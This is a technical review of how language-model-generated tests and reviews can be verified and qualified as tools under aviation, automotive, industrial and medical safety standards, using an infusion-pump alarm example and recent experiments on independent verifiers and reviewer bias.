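In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs by different models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% for five programs by the same model. The programs' failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest and smallest permitted values, and a pressure of exactly 80 kPa is also an edge case.

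Choosing two highly accurate models does not solve the problem either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

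### Separating the builder from the verifier

These studies compared programs and answers, not tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, studied tests directly. They argue that the agent that builds a program should not be the only source of evidence that it works. In their October 2026 experiment, a separate verifier tested three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans. The full procedure had five steps:

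1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder, received a specification with ten requirements and a few tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, with up to five rounds to get them right.
2. A verifier in a fresh conversation received the specification and the name of the class to test, but no code. The researchers locked the tests it wrote.
3. The verifier then read the program and added more tests. It also saw up to six small artificial changes to the program that its tests had missed.
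4. If a test failed, the builder learned which input had caused the failure and which requirement was at stake, but never saw the test itself. It could fix the program or reject the complaint as contrary to the specification.
5. The researchers ran all the tests on versions of the services with seeded faults, 46 in total.

They repeated this five times for each service. In most runs of the comparison the verifier was also Claude Sonnet 5.5, but one set-up used GPT-5.5, from another provider. The table gives the share of seeded faults that each set of tests found:

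| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average | Wrong oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first and then code | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
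| GPT-5.5, specification first and then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% |

Sion and April registered two hypotheses before the experiment. The first was that the full same-model verifier would find more faults than the builder's tests. The verifier found 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did and one less often, with 34 ties (p = 0.006). The second was that the two providers' verifiers would differ, in either direction, and they did, with GPT-5.5 doing worse.

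Two subtle faults made the difference. A payment service can give each payment a key so that it recognises a repeated request and doesn't charge twice. The builder correctly tied this key to the user but never tested this. One seeded fault tied the key to the login session instead, and the other did the same with the markers for moving through pages of results. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the full verifier caught them six times out of a possible ten.

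Fresh context may not explain the whole gain. The full verifier also used about 126,000 extra tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and received hints about what its tests had missed. A builder given the same extra tokens and hints might have achieved part of the gain. Even the verifier that saw only the specification, not the code, did extra work, though it found 90.6% of the faults.

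A bigger limitation is that all 15 of the builder's programs passed the researchers' hidden tests, so the experiment could not measure how well a verifier detects the builder's real faults. It also produced no shared misreading like the one in the pump example. The builder's programs followed the specification, but its tests did not cover everything the programs got right.

Konstantinou and colleagues' July 2026 experiment is more relevant to real faults because their models had written incorrect programs. Writing tests from the task description in a fresh conversation also helped in that experiment, but those tests still missed about three quarters of the faults.

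### Questions, wrong oracles and blocked programs

The verifier also found gaps in the specifications. When it worked from the specification first, it listed at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the specification for documents and payments. The same-model verifiers that started without the code flagged two of them in most runs, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The builder, the verifier that saw the code from the start, and GPT-5.5 never flagged either point.

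For the pump, such a verifier might flag that the requirement does not specify whether the alarm should stop when the pressure drops below 80 kPa. A model that is given the code first may instead treat whatever the program does as correct.

Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests had wrong oracles, depending on the set-up. These rates are low, but a single wrong test can block a correct program. In a suite of 100 tests, a 0.7% error rate gives about a 50% chance of at least one wrong test if the errors are independent.

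Sion and April simulated a rule that blocks a release if any test fails. With the full same-model verifier, the rule blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. Six of these blocks came from a defect in the researchers' test harness, the software that runs the tests. The harness called every test without inputs, so tests that needed inputs crashed on every program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had first counted as invalid. When they ran these tests properly, the rule blocked eight correct programs.

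The builder helped to reveal the defect by rejecting the complaints and correctly explaining why the tests had crashed. It did not change its code, and none of its programs became incorrect because of a bad test.

The software that manages a review can also hide the fact that the review was never finished. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that could count a cancelled review as completed. In a certification file, the cancelled review would look like one that found no problems.

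GPT-5.5's tests blocked no programs once the harness worked, although they had the highest rate of wrong oracles. The builder may have adapted its programs to the tests' expectations where the specification neither required nor ruled them out. That is harmless for an empty payment key, but the same adaptation could determine when a pump's alarm stops, which is a safety decision, without anyone consulting the hazard analysis.

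### Would a different model find different mistakes?

The comparison between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 can't show whether a team should use models from different companies. GPT-5.5 might have done worse because it is weaker at this kind of testing, and any benefit from its different training could have been too small to compensate. It also used about 70,000 tokens, just over half as many as the full Claude verifier. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test several models, each as both builder and verifier.

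*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) shows how much the direction can matter. It counts how often a reviewer's changes fixed a failing program and how often they broke a working one:

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

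The two mixed pairs use the same two models in opposite roles, but one pair improved the results considerably while the other made them worse overall. Claude's initial programs were better, so the model checking them had fewer errors to fix and more correct code to break. A team that tested only one order could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether mixing models helps.

A second model can also add to the first one's review instead of replacing it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper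 model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Using a fresh session made little difference in Song's study. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. The gap was not significant, and the two set-ups also differed in whether Claude saw the original request. Song excluded one run because its records might not be real model output, and an unchecked automatic method matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors. This makes the result weaker evidence than Sion and April's registered comparison.

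### Asking a model for a verdict

A simpler way to use a second model is to ask it whether the code is correct. Current models seem bad at this. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to each judge 2,180 programs, half of which were wrong. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. On average the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

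These were hard cases because the agents that wrote the incorrect programs had submitted them as finished, but a reviewer is most useful for catching such faults. The result supports having the second model write executable tests, because a failing test gives an engineer something concrete to check.

Asking for an explanation can make a reviewing model stricter without making it more accurate. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* by Jin and Chen (2026), older models judged whether short programs met their requirements without running them. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs when it could only answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. It accepted fewer faulty programs with the longer prompt, but it had accepted only 2.4% of them with the yes-or-no prompt.

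Across all five models in that study, 14% of the explanations for false rejections cited a requirement the model had made up. Another 13% cited a boundary error that did not exist, such as confusing "more than" with "at least". Such a reviewer could reject a pump program that correctly alarms at 80 kPa.

Models may also favour their own work. Claude 3 Opus rejected fewer of its own user stories than of any other model's, but that could mean that it wrote better stories. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a model had answered badly and compared how often it preferred its own answer to a better one with how often it preferred another model's equally bad answer. On average, uncertainty about the right answer explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, but some real bias remained. Using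 a different model as the judge avoids that bias, but it doesn't help if the new judge also can't work out the right answer.

Models have similar problems when they review whole safety arguments. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and one for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The models found and described some real weaknesses, but they also made things up and gave advice too general to use. The researchers concluded that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them. They scored how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, and those scores don't show how many flaws the models missed.

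### What fresh context, a different model and a person each add

Giving the verifier a fresh context keeps the builder's code and reasoning out of the tests. For the pump, the verifier should write its tests from the requirement and list its questions before it sees any code. It can then read the code to look for cases it missed. Using a fresh context is the best-supported of the three measures, and it doesn't require a second provider. It won't correct a misreading if the requirement's wording leads to the same one every time.

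A different model can catch some mistakes that the first one repeats, but only if it is good at the task. A team can measure this by giving both models the same requirements and counting the seeded faults that only one of them finds. The team should keep both sets of tests if each finds faults the other misses. In the experiment by Sion and April, the full Claude verifier found every fault at least as often as GPT-5.5 did, so adding GPT-5.5's tests would probably have helped very little. If two models disagree about an expected result, an engineer has good reason to check it, but the result can still be wrong when they agree.

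If the requirement doesn't specify what the pump should do, a person can find out. Two models can agree that the alarm should stop once the pressure falls, but someone responsible for the hazard analysis has to decide whether that is safe. People also misread requirements in the same ways, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and seeing a model's verdict can change their own. The engineer should therefore work out the expected result at 80 kPa from the requirement and the hazard analysis before looking at either model's answer.

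## When must a language model be qualified as a tool?

An engineer who works out the expected result at 80 kPa before reading a model's test will notice if the model got it wrong. If nobody does this, the team is relying on the model, and safety standards then require tool qualification, which means producing evidence that the model is reliable enough for that use.

The standards use different terms, but most consider what a tool error could do to the product and whether another step would catch it. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) gives two examples. A compiler can put a fault into the product, but it needs little or no qualification if engineers manually check the machine code it produces. A program that checks coding rules can only miss faults, but it needs more qualification if a team uses its results to justify skipping some tests.

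The same tool can therefore need different evidence in different projects, which is why Bagnara dismisses talk of "certified tools" as marketing. A vendor can supply test suites and documents, but the team must qualify the tool for its own use and is responsible for the result.

### Aircraft: three criteria and five levels

DO-178C has a companion standard, DO-330, on how to qualify a tool. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper by a user group of the bodies that publish both standards, sets out when this is necessary. A team must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a DO-178C process if nobody verifies the tool's output. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on three criteria and on the assurance level of the software:

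| Criterion | What a tool error could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, when the team also uses the tool's result to cut other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error in the one activity that the tool automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

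A tool that generates level A code from diagrams needs TQL-1, which has 76 objectives, if nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. Most tools need only TQL-5, which has 14. For TQL-5, the team writes down what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it in the team's own working environment. The team doesn't need to know how the vendor built the tool.

A tool that searches requirements for contradictions falls under criterion 3 if it only replaces the engineers' own search, and under criterion 2 if the team also drops some integration tests because the tool found nothing. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, and a team that drops those tests has removed one. At levels A and B, the tool therefore needs TQL-4, which calls for a description of everything the tool does,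 some detail of its architecture, and evidence that it meets its requirements. If the vendor can't supply this, the team can qualify the tool at TQL-5 by keeping the integration tests.

A team can avoid qualifying a tool by independently verifying its output. For a tool that might miss errors, the Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that this check must also confirm the activity the tool performed. This condition is hard to meet when a model reviews requirements. If the model reads 200 requirements and flags eight, an engineer who reads only those eight has not confirmed that the other 192 are sound, and would have to repeat the review to do so.

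### Cars: impact and detection

Clause 11 of ISO 26262, part 8, combines two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a tool can neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team can be highly confident of preventing or catching the tool's errors, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is low or unknown. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

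| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For a tool at TCL3 in an ASIL C or D project, the standard highly recommends either validating the tool or using one whose developer followed a safety standard. Makers of general language models are not known to follow such a standard, so validation is the realistic option. Bagnara explains that a team has to validate a tool in its own environment, with the exact configuration it uses in production.

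Because detection counts, a team can often add a check instead of qualifying a tool. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed 37 tools used in a car software project. At first, 11 were at TCL2 or TCL3. The project then added checks, most of which took little effort, such as reading a log file to see whether the compiler ran with the right settings. Ten of the 11 dropped to TCL1. Most of the researchers worked for a company that had built software for this kind of analysis. None of the checks involved judging whether a test matched a requirement written in English.

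### Factories, railways and medical devices

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools by what they produce. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, lists its three classes:

- **T1:** the output cannot contribute to the executable program, as with a text editor or a requirements tool that generates no code.
- **T2:** the tool supports testing or verification. Its errors can hide defects but cannot directly create them in the program.
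- **T3:** the output can contribute to the program, directly or indirectly, as with a compiler.

For T2 and T3 tools, the team must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail, and take measures against those failures. EL-Sayed criticises the standard for having no similar requirement for T1 tools, even though their errors can also affect safety.

The draft third edition, as EL-Sayed described it in November 2024, is closer to ISO 26262. It takes into account how easily a team can detect a tool's errors and the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A tool that can miss errors would need no minimum qualification level at SIL 2 if the team can detect the tool's errors directly in its output. At SIL 4 it would need level 1, 2 or 3 out of four, depending on how easily the team can detect its errors.

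EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, uses the same three classes. LDRA's *Clarifying and fulfilling test tool qualification requirements* quotes clause 6.7.4.2 of the standard, which requires a team to justify its choice of T2 and T3 tools, identify failures that could affect their output, and have measures to avoid or handle those failures. When a tool replaces manual work, Bagnara's extract from EN 50128 allows a team to check the tool's output with the same steps it would use for work done by hand. A railway team could therefore review a model's tests the way it reviews its engineers' tests.

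The text that LDRA quotes from IEC 62304, the medical software standard, has no comparable classes. Clause 5.1.10 requires manufacturers to control the tools and settings that could affect the device's software, which mainly means recording versions and managing changes. A team developing pump software therefore has no table for classifying its language model. It could borrow DO-330, which is also meant for other industries, although each industry has to define its own criteria.

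### Four uses of the same model

All of these standards are older than today's language models and do not classify them. The table below is therefore an interpretation, and an authority could disagree with any entry. It covers four uses that a team might make of a single model:

| Use | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises on user stories, and an engineer checks all the advice | No qualification | TCL1 if the checking is reliable | T1 |
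| Replaces a requirements review | TQL-5, or TQL-4 at levels A and B if the team also cuts other work | Probably TCL3 | T1 or T2 |
| Writes tests, and an engineer reviews every one | No qualification | TCL1 if the review is reliable | T2, with the review as a safeguard |
| Writes tests that the team runs without review | At least TQL-5, or TQL-4 at levels A and B if the team also cuts other work | Probably TCL3 | T2, and the team needs another safeguard |

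When a model advises on user stories, the low classification holds only if the engineer also reviews the stories the model does not flag. If the engineer reads only the flagged stories, the model has replaced the engineer's review of the rest.

Qualification also depends on whether the model comments on a user story or rewrites it. Suppose it replaces "high" with "120 kPa" and nobody checks the number. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts requirements among the outputs through which a tool can introduce an error into the software, so the model would fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-1 at level A. IEC 61508 is less clear. Its examples place requirements tools in T1, but an invented threshold contributes indirectly to the program, which fits the definition of T3.

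If a model replaces a requirements review, a cautious team would place it in T2, which covers tools that help verify "the design or executable code". A strict reader could argue that requirements are neither and choose T1, but then nobody would have to analyse the errors of a model that is supposed to find missing hazards. Under ISO 26262, expecting later testing to catch what the model misses is weak support for claiming TD2, because requirements-based tests come from the same requirements. If no requirement mentions a broken pressure sensor, the tests probably won't cover one either.

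Review makes the biggest difference when the model writes tests. Under DO-178C and ISO 26262, the model needs some qualification only if the team stops reviewing the tests. Under IEC 61508, the model stays in class T2 either way, because the class depends on the kind of tool, but a team that stops reviewing loses its main safeguard.

Running the tests is a poor substitute for reading them, because a test that wrongly expects no alarm at 80 kPa will pass on the faulty pump.

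An authority might well ask for more than TQL-5 if a model writes level A tests from requirements without review. TQL-5 follows from an example by Pothon, who places a tool that turns test cases into test procedures under criterion 3. The test cases in that example already contain the expected results, whereas a model that starts from a requirement has to produce them.

Even the 14 objectives of TQL-5 would be hard to meet. The team would have to write down what it needs from the tool. If nobody reviews the tests, it presumably needs every expected result to agree with the requirement. Every verifier in Sion and April's experiment wrote some tests with wrong expected results, so none of the verifiers would have passed.

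None of these entries fits a coding agent that may also edit the program. Such an agent can introduce faults directly, so it falls under criterion 1 or T3 unless someone verifies the code.

### Independence: who has to do the checking

The stricter assurance levels also govern who may check the work. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, gives the minimum independence that IEC 61508 highly recommends for software assessments:

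| Safety integrity level | Who should carry out the assessment |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person or department, depending on the project |
| SIL 3 | An independent department or organisation, depending on the project |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

An independent person is separate from the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. At SIL 3 and 4, the standard advises against relying on an independent person from the same department. A team that accepts less independence should record its reasons.

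A model is not a person, a department or an organisation. A second model can supply more evidence, but if one engineer prompts both models and approves the result, only one person has checked the work. On this reading, a second model cannot provide the independence in the table, even if it comes from another company.

Pothon reports that, under DO-330, a team may also use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one, provided that no single error can affect both. Separate development teams and different technical approaches help meet this condition, while shared components make it harder to meet. Language models from two companies have separate development teams, but they use similar methods and, as Kim and colleagues found, often make the same mistakes. An authority would therefore have good reason to doubt that one can catch the other's errors.

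A conventional program is easier to defend as the checker. In a 2017 project for NASA, Wagner and Cofer studied this approach for tools that prove properties of software. The complex tool outputs a proof, a separate program checks it, and the team qualifies only the checker. A pump team could use a qualified coverage tool to check which combinations of conditions a model's tests exercise. However, no conventional program can interpret "80 kPa or more" in an English sentence and decide whether silence is the correct result.

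### Why language models are hard to qualify

**Nobody has a complete specification of what the model should do.** Bagnara explains that a team can validate a compiler against the published definition of its programming language, using tens of thousands of tests. There is no such definition for turning any English requirement into the right test. At TQL-5 the team has to specify only the functions it uses, but at TQL-4 and above it must describe everything the tool does, and it's hard to see how anyone could do that for a general language model.

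DO-330 also requires the team to analyse the tool's known problems at every qualification level. Vendors of ordinary tools often publish lists of defects, but a language model's weakness at boundary values is a tendency that may show up in one requirement and not in the next.

Claude Opus 4.7's recall varied widely when Shefa and colleagues repeated the same prompt. One good validation run is therefore weak evidence that the model is reliable, so a team validating it has to estimate an error rate from repeated runs.

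Suppose engineers check n generated tests and find no wrong oracle. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n,

so 300 correct tests in a row would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To get below 0.1%, the team would need 3,000. A model whose true rate is 0.7% has about a 12% chance of getting through 300 tests without an error, and practically no chance of getting through 3,000.

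*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) includes this rule in a framework for deciding how AI may take part in each piece of engineering work. The rule assumes a fixed acceptance rule and independent trials. Twenty tests of the same alarm are not independent, because one misreading of the requirement could make them all wrong. The result also applies only to requirements like those in the sample. Even an error rate of 0.1% would leave about ten wrong tests in a suite of 10,000.

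A team may need to requalify a language model when it changes. EL-Sayed reports that under IEC 61508 a team must qualify each new version of a support tool. Under DO-330, a team can reuse an earlier qualification without further work only if the tool's version, its environment and the requirements for it are all unchanged. In its 2017 circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, the US Federal Aviation Administration asks for a change impact analysis if a previously qualified tool or its environment changes.

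For a language model, the configuration probably includes the model itself, the prompt, the settings and any examples from earlier projects. A longer rating guide lowered GPT-4's agreement with the experts in the summer camp study, so a new prompt needs a new check even if it looks better. Vendors replace their models every few months, while a pump or an aircraft can stay in service for decades. A company that fixes its software ten years from now may find that the model it qualified is no longer available.

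### How far fixed versions and checked output help

Teams can avoid many of these problems. The Forum for Aeronautical Software writes that the need for qualification "should not deter applicants from using tools", and notes that aircraft projects use many unqualified ones. Even the compiler usually needs no qualification, because the team tests the program it produces.

A team can deal with updates by downloading a model's weights, storing them, and running the same version for the whole project. The stored weights also let the team repeat old work years later. However, the team may have to accept a weaker model, and keeping the same version does not remove its errors. Tan notes that repeatable output is not the same as validated output.

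If a team checks all of a language model's output, it may not need to qualify the model under DO-178C or ISO 26262, whichever model it uses. Testing the finished program can expose a compiler's mistakes. But usually no further testing will show that a generated test expects the wrong result, so someone has to compare each generated test with its requirement.

The classification therefore depends on how good that person's review is. Tan cites research showing that both experts and beginners rely too much on automated advice, and that training alone does not prevent this. So a signature on every test is not enough to justify TD1 under ISO 26262. A team would also need some evidence that its reviewers catch wrong tests, which it could gather by deliberately planting a few.

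Tan suggests deciding separately for each piece of work whether the model must be qualified. In his demonstration, a model wrote a program that draws part of an aircraft wing. Conventional software ran 23 checks on the drawing and accepted it after it passed them all. Established tools then calculated the stresses. Where there was not enough evidence that the calculated stresses were accurate, an engineer had to decide, even though the numbers looked good. Tan ran this one small case himself and does not claim that it shows the whole process to be safe.

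The pump team could divide its work similarly. A conventional program can reject any generated test that has no requirement number, never reads the alarm or never uses 80 kPa. An engineer then only has to judge whether the expected results are right and whether a case is missing. This saves effort without relying on the model.

DO-330 also offers a gradual route. According to Pothon, a team can first qualify a tool at TQL-5 for a narrow use and record how it performs. The team can then propose dropping any of its other checks that have never found an error the tool missed. This would suit a model that stays the same for years, but a team that switches models every few months would probably have to restart its record each time.

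### What regulators had decided by December 2026

The clearest official statement on AI as a tool is a paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA proposes that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Under the proposal, an organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C already contains this principle, which would exempt a test generator if every test it produces gets a full, independent review. But the paper is for discussion and creates no rule, and it doesn't explain what counts as full verification of a language model's output.

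For now, aircraft teams have to use the existing rules. The 2017 FAA circular does not mention language models, but it accepts DO-330 as a method of qualifying tools. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* refers to the same section of DO-178C.

Most of EASA's published work on AI concerns something else, namely AI that operates inside an aircraft or helps pilots and air traffic controllers. A model that writes tests for flight software never flies, so these rules don't directly cover it:

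- **NPA 2025-07**, a proposal from November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with generative AI to follow later.
- **Issue 03 of the AI Concept Paper**, from June 2026, adds other techniques and more advanced automation. It was still a proposal when EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

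EASA treats tools as a separate line of work. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" alongside this rulemaking, in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027.

The planned aviation standard ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983, also deals with products that contain machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. By June 2026, ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, listed it for the end of the year, and Tan still called it a draft in October. Even after it is published, a team that uses a model only to write tests will probably need DO-330.

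The car industry's rules could also change, because the classification above follows the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and a third edition is in preparation. ELISA reports that a draft of another standard, ISO 22440 on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools.

Until such texts are final, a team has to propose and defend its own classification. In an aircraft project, the proposal belongs in the certification plan, and Pothon advises close coordination with the authority if the team wants a lower qualification level than usual. The team should do this before it generates any tests, because if the authority later rejects the classification, the team could have to review thousands of tests by hand.

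## What checks are needed before generated output can support certification?

If an authority wants the pump team to check every generated test, the team still has to decide which checks to do and in what order. Each check catches a different kind of error. The order matters because an engineer who has already seen the code or the model's answer can no longer work out the expected result independently.

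### Eight checks for a generated test

| Check | An error it can catch in the pump project | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the requirement | A threshold of 120 kPa with no basis in the hazard analysis | Tested: inspections find defects but miss many |
| 2. Derive the expected result without the code | "No alarm" at 80 kPa, copied from a faulty program | Tested on short programs |
| 3. Run the test | A call to a function that does not exist | Tested widely |
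| 4. Confirm the trace | A pressure test filed under the sensor-failure requirement | Studies estimate mismatches, but not how many a person finds |
| 5. Measure coverage | An alarm condition that no test exercises | Tested: finds gaps, but not wrong expected results |
| 6. Inject faults | A suite that still passes when the alarm starts only above 80 kPa | Tested in experiments |
| 7. Have a qualified person review it | A wrong expected result or a missing case | Tested: results vary widely |
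| 8. Record the model version, settings and prompt | Tests from an updated model that nobody has checked | Only proposed |

No published experiment seems to have tested all eight together, so nobody knows how many wrong tests would survive the whole sequence.

For the second check, a model can propose the expected result if it works from the requirement in a fresh conversation. In the July 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written that way caught more faults than tests written straight after the faulty code. For the most important tests, an engineer should also work out the expected result by hand.

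A failing test may have exposed a real fault, so someone should compare it with the requirement before deleting it. To confirm that a test is linked to the right requirement, an engineer can ask whether a pump that violated that requirement would fail the test.

*Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) shows how to inject faults. The researchers first ran test suites from 31 people on a clean version of a program. They inspected each failing test by hand and set aside any that were wrong, such as those that contradicted the documentation. Then they ran every suite on 37 versions with one seeded fault each, and counted a fault as detected if at least one test failed. A pump team can do the same with its own program, as long as the seeded faults include dangerous ones from the hazard analysis.

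Record-keeping has to start with the first prompt, even though it comes last in the table. Patil (2025), in *A Blueprint for AI-Driven Software Quality*, surveyed more than 220 papers on language models in software quality and found that nearly 19% did not name the model. If a certification file also failed to name the model, a team that later learned that one model version mishandles boundary values could not tell which tests to recheck.

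### How many wrong tests do reviewers catch?

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers judge whether assertions written by older GPT models were correct. Each assertion was a general rule that a function's result should satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases.

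Experience made no measurable difference, and explanations of the assertions did not help either. People were less accurate with incomplete explanations than with exact ones, and more confident than with no explanation.

One function returns the items that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. An incorrect assertion about this function looked plausible but would reject a correct result if the first list contained an item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. People also took longer to reject an incorrect assertion (123 seconds on average) than to accept it by mistake (97 seconds), so hurried reviewers will probably miss more errors.

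A pump engineer might do better, because "alarm at 80 kPa" is much easier to judge than a general rule about lists. But older research on human inspections does not support assuming a high catch rate. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found that inspections caught a median of 30% of defects, with a range of 8.5% to 92.7%.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tests for the pump and 2% of them have wrong oracles. That makes 20 wrong tests. If reviewers catch 80% of them, the number left is

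1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.80) = 4.

The 80% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Catch rate | Wrong tests left |
|---|---|
| 80% (invented) | 4 |
| 49% (programmers judging incorrect assertions) | About 10 |
| 30% (median for inspections) | 14 |

Reviewers also reject correct tests. If they wrongly rejected 26% of the 980 correct ones, as the programmers did with correct assertions, the team would have to separate about 10 real errors from about 255 false alarms.

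A second reviewer who also catches 80% would reduce the four remaining tests to 0.8 on average, but only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to notice. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a mistake like the one in the list function, both will miss it 81% of the time.

### Does trust in the model lower detection?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Some studies suggest that it affects software reviews. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with planted problems. They started some reviews from scratch and others from a review written by GPT-4. Developers found a median of 50% of the problems either way, although GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of them on average. Developers who started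 with GPT-4's comments kept most of them, mainly looked at the lines it had mentioned, and added almost none of the planted problems it had missed.

The same thing could happen if a model reviews the pump's tests first. An engineer might check the model's comments carefully and never notice that no test covers air in the line.

Effort and attitude also affect human review. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they thought well of AI. A review tool in which "approve" takes one click and "reject" requires a written report would therefore encourage approvals. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), some students felt less responsible for tests that ChatGPT had written and were more inclined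 to accept them uncritically.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four, and three others that found much weaker evidence of the bias, tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the remaining studies used paid online workers with little reason to be careful.

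*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People wrote all of the code, but some of it was labelled as written by a language model. Reviewers scanned the labelled code just as thoroughly and spent more time on it, up to 60% more when the code was complex. The researchers did not measure whether reviewers found more faults, so the extra time may not have helped.

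In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice. In 29, they corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice. Because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right, the rate at which wrong advice misled experts must be higher than 7%. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

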